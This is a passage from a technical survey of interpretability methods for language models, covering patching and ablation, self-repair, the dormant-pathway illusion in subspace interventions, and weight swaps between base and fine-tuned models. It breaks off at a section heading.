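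Noising and denoising also give different results when a later component depends on an earlier one. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution.

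### Separating content from damage

In real models, swapping in corrupted content is different from removing a component. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which removes what varies between prompts but keeps what they share. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare swapping with zeroing to tell whether a component matters because it carries information specific to the prompt or because later layers need its output whatever the prompt is about.

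Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition (IGSD) adapts a statistical technique that divides the variance of an output among its inputs. In GPT-2 small, it treats the attention and the MLP of each of the 12 layers as separate groups, 24 in all.

1. For each prompt $x_A$, the researchers record $Y_A$, the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one.
2. They choose a donor from the ten most similar prompts. Similarity depends on $Y$ and on how strongly each layer contributes directly to the output, and not on wording or meaning.
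3. They replace the group's output at the last token with the donor's, and record $Y_{\text{swap}}$.
4. In a separate run they set the same output to zero, and record $Y_{\text{zero}}$.
5. Over all the pairs they compute

$$S_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_A - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y_A)}, \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_A - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y_A)}, \qquad \delta = S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{zero}}$$

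The denominator is $2\,\text{Var}(Y)$, the mean squared difference between two unrelated values of $Y$ with the same variance, so a swap that replaced $Y$ with an unrelated prompt's value would score 1. Guo and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a sign that the intervention has pushed the model into an abnormal state, and they don't interpret results for that group. They read a positive $\delta$ as evidence that a group carries content, and a negative $\delta$ as evidence that the model mainly needs the group to be present.

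On 500 pairs of factual prompts, the first MLP in GPT-2 small had the highest swap index of the 24 groups, at 0.181, and a $\delta$ of 0.103. It ranked lower on standard scores, coming ninth by zero ablation, eleventh by its direct contribution to the answer's logit, and thirteenth by a refined form of attribution patching. In one example, replacing the first MLP's output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th.

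The researchers controlled what the donor and recipient had in common to find out what the swap transferred. A factual prompt combines a subject (Yahoo! Tech) with a relation (is owned by). The table gives the swap index for 141 pairs of each kind. Layers are numbered from zero.

| What donor and recipient share | First MLP | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither subject nor relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
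| Relation | 0.081 | 0.067 |
| Subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |

Swapping the first MLP loses most of its effect when the two prompts share a relation, and swapping the attention in layer 9 loses most of its effect when they share a subject. Guo and colleagues conclude that the first MLP carries the relation and that the layer 9 attention retrieves information about the subject. Holding late layers at their clean values after swapping the first MLP removed 82% of the squared change, so the first MLP affects the answer mostly through later processing.

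The crossover is good evidence that the two groups respond to different things, but the first MLP may carry something less abstract than the relation. Prompts with the same relation tend to share their wording, often including the last word. The first MLP acts after only one layer of attention, so its output at the last token probably depends heavily on that word. Swapping "by" for "in" could account for much of the effect. Comparing different relations whose prompts end in the same word would test this.

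### What the signed difference measures

A positive $\delta$ also doesn't quite mean that wrong content does more harm than no content. Suppose a component's effect on $Y$ is the sum of a constant part $m$ and a part $c$ that varies between prompts with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Zeroing removes $m + c$, while a swap replaces $c$ with an independent $c'$ and leaves $m$ alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m+c)^2\big] = m^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(c'-c)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2$$

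The difference, $\sigma^2 - m^2$, is positive whenever the varying part is larger than the constant part. If $m$ is zero, the swap index is exactly twice the zeroing index, because the swap removes one prompt's content and adds another's. A component can therefore have a positive $\delta$ even if the wrong content has no special misleading effect on the model.

Guo and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Their assumptions include small, roughly linear effects, donors and recipients that are interchangeable after matching, and a varying part that is uncorrelated with the fluctuations in the constant part. They acknowledge that nobody can measure the resulting error bound in a real model. One check is possible with the data, because the ratio of the two indices can't exceed 2 in the simple version. The ratio was 2.31 for the first MLP in GPT-2 small, which could be sampling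 error, but 5.37 for the first MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The second value is hard to explain without nonlinear effects, so the sign of $\delta$ is less reliable evidence about content there.

The jump from ninth place to first may also be partly due to the scoring. IGSD squares each change, so increases and decreases in $Y$ both add to the total. In at least one of the paper's tests, the researchers score zero ablation by the average drop in $Y$, where increases and decreases can cancel. Mean ablation with a squared score also ranks the first MLP first. Comparing the rankings from swaps and zero ablation, both scored by squared changes, would separate the effect of the donor's content from the effect of squaring.

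Matching the donors made little difference. The first MLP's swap index was 0.181 with matched donors, 0.202 with random factual donors, and 0.196 with donors from the task about Mary and John. With random noise it was 0.101, more than half the matched score. The total index is therefore weak evidence that the swap transferred factual content, and the main evidence for that comes from the controlled subjects and relations.

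A group's role also depends on the task. For the sentence about Mary and John, the first MLP had a negative $\delta$ (−0.122) and attention in layer 9 had a strongly positive one (+0.446). In Qwen, the first attention layer had the largest swap effect on factual prompts, but its $\delta$ was strongly negative, so it isn't a content channel by the paper's definition. The experiments cover only these two small models and single-token answers. They also cover only interventions at the last token, so a component that acts at the subject's tokens could score close to zero.

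### Why neither test bounds the other

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, states the difference between swapping and removal exactly for an idealised network. Each component $i$ writes a fixed direction into the residual stream, multiplied by an amount $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input. The model's decision is the sign of a score, and $\beta_i$ is how much the score changes per unit of $\alpha_i$. For donor $x_d$ and recipient $x_r$, the changes in the recipient's score are

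$$\text{swap: } \beta_i\big[\alpha_i(x_d) - \alpha_i(x_r)\big], \qquad \text{removal: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_r)$$

Swapping a component measures how much its output differs between the two inputs, while removing it measures how large its output is on the recipient input alone. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other, so a component can have a large swap effect and a small removal effect, or the reverse.

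Khemais proves this with a construction that works for two or more components. With two components and $\beta_i = 1$, each contributes −0.5 to the recipient's score and +1 to the donor's, for totals of −1 and +2. Swapping either component raises the recipient's score by 1.5, to +0.5, which is sufficient to reverse the decision. Removing either one raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the decision stands and neither component is necessary for it.

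In the opposite case, removing a component changes the decision but swapping it does not. If a component writes −2 on both inputs and the recipient's score is −1, swapping the component changes nothing, while removing it raises the score to +1 and reverses the decision. A researcher who relied on swaps would miss this component, which might hold no information that distinguishes the inputs and still be essential to the computation.

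Swapping and removal give different results because a swap puts in the donor's value and removal doesn't. Khemais presents the theorem as a contrast between interventions on activations and on weights, but that contrast doesn't explain the difference. The paper also proves that, for a single component and a given input, removing a direction from the component's output weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from the component's output during the run.

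The paper's experiments use small transformers trained to look up values in a list of pairs. A marker shows whether the query gives the key itself or a fixed substitute for it. In one network, a swap between the two formats was sufficient only at the output of the first-layer MLP, where it flipped 85% of answers, with a median recovery fraction of 104%. When Khemais removed the corresponding directions from the weights, the network still answered 57% of the recipient-format questions correctly.

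Khemais calls the component "far from ablation-necessary", but 57% is also far below normal performance if this network reached the 95% accuracy that the paper required of its five main networks. The result fits the theorem, but it isn't clear evidence of redundancy because the search found only one sufficient site. The removal may also have been incomplete, since the paper's standard procedure targets only enough directions to cover 90% of the variation in the donor–recipient differences.

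The formulas assume that removing one component leaves every other component's output unchanged. In a real transformer, later layers read the altered residual stream, so their outputs can change too. Across 39 combinations of removed components in five networks, the formulas' predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83). A threshold that seemed to separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones in the first 14 combinations failed on the full set.

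### Self-repair

Sometimes the later changes compensate for what the researcher removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that, in factual recall, knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect on the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related finding in GPT-2 small, where ablating a head that copies the missing name in the sentence about Mary and John activates a backup head that copies the name instead.

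Self-repair makes an important component look less important. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the right answer's logit. If later components offset 70% of the drop when the head is removed, about the proportion that Heimersheim and Nanda cite from the Hydra work, the logit falls by only 0.6. A researcher could still detect the head's normal contribution, but would underestimate it by 70%.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the size of this repair in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. For each attention head, it compares the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head receives content from another prompt. If the logit falls by less than the direct effect, other components have compensated. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so ablation still caused a small but noticeable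 change. The repair occurred even though the heads received realistic content instead of zeros, so swapping doesn't prevent the problem.

Self-repair resembles the toy circuit in which either head is enough, except that a backup head changes its output after the removal, while head B in the toy circuit does the same thing whether or not A works. Khemais's construction also combines strong swap effects with weak removal effects, but it involves no repair, so a weak removal effect isn't enough to show that repair occurred. Measuring the other heads' direct contributions before and after the removal can show whether they changed. This matters for claims about normal use, because a backup head may contribute very little in an ordinary run.

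Language models are not trained to compensate for a removed attention layer, and *The Hydra Effect* describes this behaviour as surprising because it seems to waste parameters. The paper leaves open what the compensating heads respond to and whether the same heads compensate in different contexts.

### Removing the function-vector heads

Function-vector experiments mostly use injection, so showing whether the heads matter in ordinary few-shot runs requires a removal test. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran one on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Earlier work had proposed each kind as the mechanism behind learning from examples in a prompt.

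Yin and Steinhardt gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. For the induction score, they ran the model on a random sequence of 50 tokens repeated once and measured how much attention the head paid to the token it would need to copy. For the function-vector score, they used the indirect effect on prompts with shuffled answers. They then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, on 19 tasks not used in the scoring.

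Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but some of the induction heads also had high function-vector scores. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But the top heads on one score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

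The researchers therefore repeated the test, removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large loss. The effect first attributed to induction heads evidently came largely from heads with both properties.

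This complements the injection results by showing that heads able to supply a task to a zero-shot prompt also matter when the model gets the task from examples. However, the comparison with induction heads favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt choose function-vector heads for their effect on correct answers in few-shot tasks, which is close to the outcome they later measure, while they choose induction heads for their attention on random text. Testing on separate tasks prevents the scores from fitting particular answers, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

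The exclusion test also can't show that induction heads play no part. If function-vector heads can compensate for missing induction heads, leaving them in place hides the loss from removing the induction heads. Removing both sets together would help to detect this. A loss well above the sum of the losses from removing each set separately would suggest that each set partly compensates for the other.

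The results also depend on how in-context learning is measured. Earlier studies often measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The term "in-context learning" therefore covers two abilities that depend most on different heads.

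### When several explanations pass the same tests

Combining swaps with removals rules out many mistaken explanations, but more than one explanation can survive. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, which map true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output, and examined two strategies. One finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets that circuit. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that match it under interventions.

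Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the network's activations. The researchers could enumerate the candidates, so a better search wouldn't have removed the ambiguity.

The first toy circuit has a simple version of this problem. A researcher who keeps head A and corrupts B still gets +3, and so does one who keeps B and corrupts A. They could report circuits with no head in common, and both circuits would fully preserve the answer. (The successful edits at random heads in the truthfulness experiment raise a similar difficulty for claims about location.)

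It is unclear how far the result extends to language models. A large model allows many more candidate explanations than a tiny network, but each explanation must also match far more behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point to one possible response, a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. In the toy circuit, corrupting both heads together would refute the claim that the answer depends on A alone, because it would show that B had been enough to preserve the answer. Extra tests like this can eliminate candidates, but more than one may remain.

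Uniqueness also matters more for some purposes than for others. An engineer may not need to choose between two circuits that predict the same results for every planned edit. But if someone claims that the task information lies only in one circuit, a second circuit that passes the same tests is direct evidence against that claim.

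## Effects that the intervention itself creates

A swap can leave the model in a state that neither run produced. For example, when SITE replaces about half of the attention heads, those heads hold averages from few-shot prompts while the others still process a prompt with no examples. If no ordinary prompt produces that combination, the later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never do. The answer can then change as the researcher hoped, but for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally performs the task.

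### Activations that never occur together

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses simple geometry to show how easily a swap can create activations that the model does not normally produce. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, the donor is at $(r, 0)$ and the recipient at $(0, r)$. Swapping in only the donor's horizontal coordinate gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.4r$ from the centre. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the two values never occur together. Given enough swaps, the same thing happens with almost any shape, the exception being a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

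They also tested three methods that researchers use on language models. The first adds the average difference between two classes of activation, and the second replaces an activation with a reconstruction from learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a set of directions so that swapping in the donor's values along them produces the output that a hypothesis predicts. With all three, the altered activations differed more from ordinary activations than ordinary activations differ from one another. Common methods can therefore produce off-distribution states, but three tests aren't enough to estimate what share of published swaps is affected.

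Such a state may be harmless. If $W$ is the next weight matrix and the swap shifts the activation $h$ by a vector $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$, then $W(h+\delta) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues call a divergence *pernicious* when it undermines the researcher's claim, for instance by activating a hidden pathway (one that is inactive in ordinary runs). The same divergence may be acceptable if the claim is only that the intervention controls the output.

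Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of its three hidden units is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network assign both class B inputs to A. For one of them, the whole score comes from a unit that is inactive on every ordinary input. Grant and colleagues conclude that the intervention changes the classification only in this way, but by their own numbers, the other input's score comes from a unit that also identifies an ordinary A input. A single intervention can therefore work through a normal mechanism on one input and an artificial one on another, and the average success rate would not reveal the difference.

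### A swap that opens a dormant pathway

A swap along one direction can succeed even if the model never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that takes a number $x$ and returns it unchanged:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The coordinate $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is *disconnected*. The coordinate $h_2$ is *dormant*, because it could change the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output.

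Take a recipient run with $x = 1$ and a donor run with $x = -1$. In the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the recipient is at $(1, 0)$ and the donor at $(-1, 0)$. Now swap along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, which means replacing the recipient's projection onto $v$ with the donor's:

$$h_r + (v\cdot h_d - v\cdot h_r)\,v = (1,0) + \big(-\sqrt2\big)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,-1)$$

The two runs differ along the diagonal only because of the disconnected coordinate, but the swap applies that difference to both coordinates. It moves the dormant coordinate from 0 to −1, a value it never takes in an ordinary run. Since $h_3$ is still 1, the output is $2(-1) + 1 = -1$, which matches the donor run's output.

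| Swapped | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Judged by the output, the diagonal is as good as $h_3$. Yet swapping the whole plane that contains the diagonal has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task about Mary and John. Their donor and recipient prompts differed only in which name came first. Earlier work had found heads in layers 7 and 8 that write this information at the last token, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these groups, but the earlier work had found no significant contribution from it. The researchers used DAS to train a direction in the MLP's hidden activations, and another in the residual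 stream after layer 8, so that a swap would shift the model towards the wrong name. If $d$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong names, their score is

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{swap}}}{d_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 100% means the swap removed the model's preference for the right name, and a negative score means the preference grew.

| Swapped at the last token | Logit difference removed | Prompts where the wrong name won |
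|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The trained direction removed nearly half of the preference for the right name, while swapping the whole MLP made that preference 8% stronger. The direction also worked only with both of its parts, as the diagonal did. An MLP can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, its output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output.

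Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so finding an effective direction through training is poor evidence that the original MLP contains any.

Dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing found little sign of them. ROME adds a fixed vector to an MLP's output, scaled according to the incoming activation, and a swap along one direction does nearly the same. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues built single-direction interventions that often closely approximated ROME edits. When they removed the part of each direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Such an edit could therefore work in many layers, whether or not the fact is stored there.

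### The dispute over dormant pathways

A 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues disputes the dormant-pathway interpretation, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes the disagreement as being about how often such cases arise in practice.

Makelov and colleagues discuss an alternative interpretation, in which the component contains two signals that normally cancel. In the small network, swapping along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, gives the hidden state (0, 1, 1) and an output of 3. Swapping along one diagonal lowers the output by 2 and swapping along the other raises it by 2, so swapping both has no effect. They consider real cancelling pairs unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain one.

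They also concede that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of axes. After a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the diagonal becomes the coordinate that carries the number. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. The argument for an illusion is therefore stronger if the MLP is a natural unit of the model than if the division into components is just a convenience. The choice between these interpretations may matter little for a claim about normal use, because on either one the MLP's net contribution in an ordinary run is very different from the 46.7% that the trained direction suggests.

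### Training objectives that inflate an effect

The residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues present as a success, also had a larger effect than the whole state it belongs to (140.7% against 123.6%). They have other evidence for this direction, such as its similarity to the one that most changes which name the later heads attend to (cosine similarity 0.78), but the extra 17 percentage points still need an explanation.

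Tanyel and Ayvaz give a general one. Let $\Delta$ be the donor's state minus the recipient's, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score, here the log odds of the donor's answer over the recipient's. If the effects are roughly linear, then

$$\text{whole-state swap: } w\cdot\Delta, \qquad \text{swap along unit vector } d\text{: } (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the single-direction effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$. The effect of one direction can therefore exceed $w\cdot\Delta$ only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

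In their two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$. Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway swap moves the state by 0.354 along a coordinate on which donor and recipient agree, and the perpendicular swap moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the negative effect isn't a separate mechanism. If $w = (0,1)$, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and the new $w$ has an effect of 0.5. This is another example of the dormant pathway.

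When all pairs share the same gradient direction, the largest possible effect of one direction depends on the angle $\theta$ between that direction and the average $\Delta$:

$$\frac{\text{largest single-direction effect}}{\text{whole-state effect}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The median angle in their measurements was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

Training tends to find these directions. The usual loss for DAS, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the donor's answer becomes more probable, even after the effect has passed that of swapping the whole state. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions in the last layer's state at the final token, where a whole-state swap reproduces the donor's output exactly. They used 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and kept 1,168 model-task combinations that met their criteria. With cross-entropy,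 swapping along the trained direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in 1,103 of them, and the median ratio of the first effect to the second ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models.

Directions trained from the same starting points, but with a loss that penalised any distance from the whole-state effect, had effects a median of 3.0% away from it. The model and the starting directions were the same, so most of the excess must come from the objective. The second kind of direction isn't better evidence for a concept, because it was trained to have an effect of that size.

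### Testing detectors with planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which swaps succeed for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen created cases with a known answer by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

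Each planted unit reads the input $x$ of a later MLP along a direction $u$:

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u\cdot x - b)$$

The threshold $b$ is higher than $u\cdot x$ on every benchmark prompt, so the unit stays off and doesn't change the model's answers. An intervention that pushes the activation past the threshold turns the unit on. Liu and Chen repeated each successful intervention with the planted units off to see whether its success depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-activation swaps, mean differences at various strengths, and directions trained with DAS.

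They measured how well several detectors separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The pathway pushes individual neurons outside their normal range in some configurations, while in others every neuron stays within its range and only the combination of values is unusual.

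| Detector | Neurons leave their normal range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest ordinary activation at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restricting later neurons to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later activations onto nearby ordinary ones, then restricting them | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from ordinary activations at the intervention site was often worse than guessing for detecting wrong-mechanism successes, because these tended to be *closer* to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine change often needs a larger one. Their collection of interventions may exaggerate this pattern, since it includes mean differences at up to five times their normal strength.

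The other detectors rerun the intervention while keeping later MLP neurons within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. For some of the pathways, this restriction is almost the same as switching off the planted units, so the high scores in the middle column are partly a result of how the detectors work. No detector was reliable on the harder test in the last column. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, none was clearly better than guessing.

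DAS readily used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with the detectable kind of pathway, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help much when they also prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining pronoun successes still depended on planted pathways.

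In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, DAS produced a few suspicious cases when it could not use the genuine direction or the main axis of variation. For "is" and "are", 49 of its 154 successes relied on out-of-range activity.

These figures give only limited support to the view that dormant pathways are rare, for two reasons. The same test missed at least 97% of planted successes in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual. Liu and Chen also intervened on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had argued is less prone to the illusion than an MLP's hidden activations, so both sides would expect a low rate there.

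### Alignment maps without restrictions

DAS normally looks for variables along linear directions. Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied more flexible *alignment maps*, which translate between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. In Liu and Chen's summary, they showed that a sufficiently expressive map can align any network with any algorithm. This result depends on several assumptions, including, according to Grant and colleagues, a sufficiently powerful non-linear map.

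For example, suppose a version of the network that adds three numbers starts by adding the first two, but a researcher hypothesizes that it starts by adding the last two. If every input produces a different activation, an unrestricted map can recover the input from the activation and rewrite it as the first number, the second number, and the sum of the last two.

1. The recipient input (1, 2, 3) becomes (1, 2, 5).
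2. The donor input (4, 5, 7) becomes (4, 5, 12).
3. Swapping the last entry gives (1, 2, 12).
4. The map turns this back into the activation for the input (1, 2, 10), and the network outputs 13.

The hypothesis predicts 1 + 12 = 13, so it passes, and it would pass for every other pair because the map itself adds the last two numbers. The example assumes that the activations are all different, the network answers correctly on every input involved, and the map is unrestricted. The network also produces the swapped state on an ordinary input, so a check for off-distribution states would not flag it.

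Restricting the map, usually to a linear one, keeps it from doing much of the computation itself. But using a linear map assumes that the network stores information linearly. If the network stores a variable in a non-linear form, a linear map may miss the variable and the correct algorithm may fail the test. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an observation by Sutter and colleagues that even a linear map can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map may have learned the task. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights would show how much the map can achieve without the network's training.

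### Task vectors that never came from the model

The injected content can also come from training. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, didn't take their vectors from few-shot runs. They added a vector $\theta$ to an activation in a zero-shot prompt and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question}, \theta)$$

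while the model's weights stayed fixed. In Llama3.1-8B, they tested this on seven tasks, which included capitals, antonyms and classifying film reviews.

| Vector added at the middle layer | At the last token | At the fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between few-shot and zero-shot states | 37.80% | 2.16% |
| Function vector | 37.30% | 2.68% |
| Trained vector | 83.49% | 78.39% |

The model itself scored slightly under 80% with eight examples in the prompt. Trained vectors kept some of their effect in late layers, where extracted vectors mostly fail.

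The result at the fourth token is especially relevant to claims about location. As with the earlier tokens in the Qwen3 models, a vector can affect the answer from a position where the model isn't known to keep a usable task representation. (SITE's trained masks and Wang and Veitch's optimised edits at random heads raise the same problem for the choice of heads.)

Yang and colleagues point out that trained vectors move later activations towards those of few-shot runs, and infer that the vectors capture the essence of learning from examples. The similarity is relevant, but any vector that produces the same answers must make the final activations similar in some respects. One of their results suggests that much of what the vectors carry concerns the set of possible answers. A vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 46.21% on a second dataset with the same two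 labels, "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the other five tasks. Guessing between two labels would score about as well on the second dataset, so the vector may have transferred the labels but little of the ability to judge.

### Checks for a real experiment

The check that needs the least compute is to swap the whole component that contains the trained direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring this whole-state swap both alone and added to a swap at one other part of the sentence in the same layer, in case the site matters only in combination. If neither measurement shows an effect but the trained direction does, the site is suspect. In six small models, trained directions had larger effects than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach, and 4,300 sites were suspect by this rule. Most effects at these suspect sites were small, with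 a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

The effects that an intervention creates can also be large. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole state at a verb in a film review moved the answer by 9% of that total, while the trained direction moved it by 86%. Keeping the later attention patterns at their original values removed nearly all of the difference. Evidently, the trained direction made the last token attend more to the verb, and the whole-state swap did not.

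The whole-state swap is a useful reference, but it can still combine states from two runs, which is the weakness described at the start of this section. In Pythia-410M, swapping the states at two words moved the answer by about 120% of the effect of changing the entire input. A whole-state swap can also show no effect when two genuine signals cancel. For a direction inside an MLP, a researcher can add Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. If most of the effect disappears, the direction probably relied on a dormant pathway.

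Distance from ordinary activations is worth reporting, but the planted pathways show that a small distance at the site does not rule out hidden pathways. It is better to measure the later layers too, especially if the researcher restricts them to ordinary values and checks whether the answer stays the same. To reduce the distance during training, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each swapped state towards the average of ordinary states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. They warn that this lowers the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out.

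Testing on held-out questions only partly guards against this illusion. Makelov and colleagues measured the 46.7% on names, objects and sentence templates not used in training, so the illusion generalised. In the last-layer tests by Tanyel and Ayvaz, trained directions still exceeded the whole-state effect on held-out questions about facts in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could. New questions can show that a direction's effect isn't limited to the training items, but a dormant pathway may work equally well on all of them.

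Testing an intervention in a new setting is more demanding. In an artificial classification task, Grant and colleagues trained directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. The further the swapped states were from ordinary states during training, the worse the directions did on the new classes, and this distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. Todd and colleagues ran a comparable test for function vectors by changing the prompt template. Grant and colleagues also give a reason to vary the surrounding text. In their example of a hidden side effect, the same intervention produces the intended class in one context and an unrelated class in another, although the second context would not cause the error by itself.

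## Swapping weights and layers between models

Unlike the activation swaps described so far, a weight swap stays in place for every later prompt and every token the model generates. The donor is another model, usually a fine-tuned version of the recipient, and the aim is to find which training changes produced a new ability.

Even on a single prompt, a weight swap moves something different. Suppose a base model $b$ and a specialised model $s$ process the same prompt, and one component multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Its outputs in the two models differ by

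$$W_s h_s - W_b h_b = (W_s - W_b)\,h_b + W_s\,(h_s - h_b)$$

Swapping the weights into the base model adds only the first term, because the new weights still act on the base model's state. Swapping in the specialised model's output adds both terms, so it includes whatever the earlier layers contributed. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two results can differ.

| Component | $W$, base → specialised | $h$, base → specialised | Weight swap | Activation swap |
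|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | 1 → 3 | 2 → 2 | +4 | +4 |
| Relay | 2 → 2 | 1 → 3 | 0 | +4 |
| Changed, but needs a changed input | 1 → 3 | 0 → 2 | 0 | +6 |

An activation swap makes the relay look as important as the source, even though training never changed the relay's weights. A weight swap avoids this mistake but misses the component in the last row, which training did change, because the base model never produces the input that component depends on.

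### Grafting fine-tuned weights onto a base model

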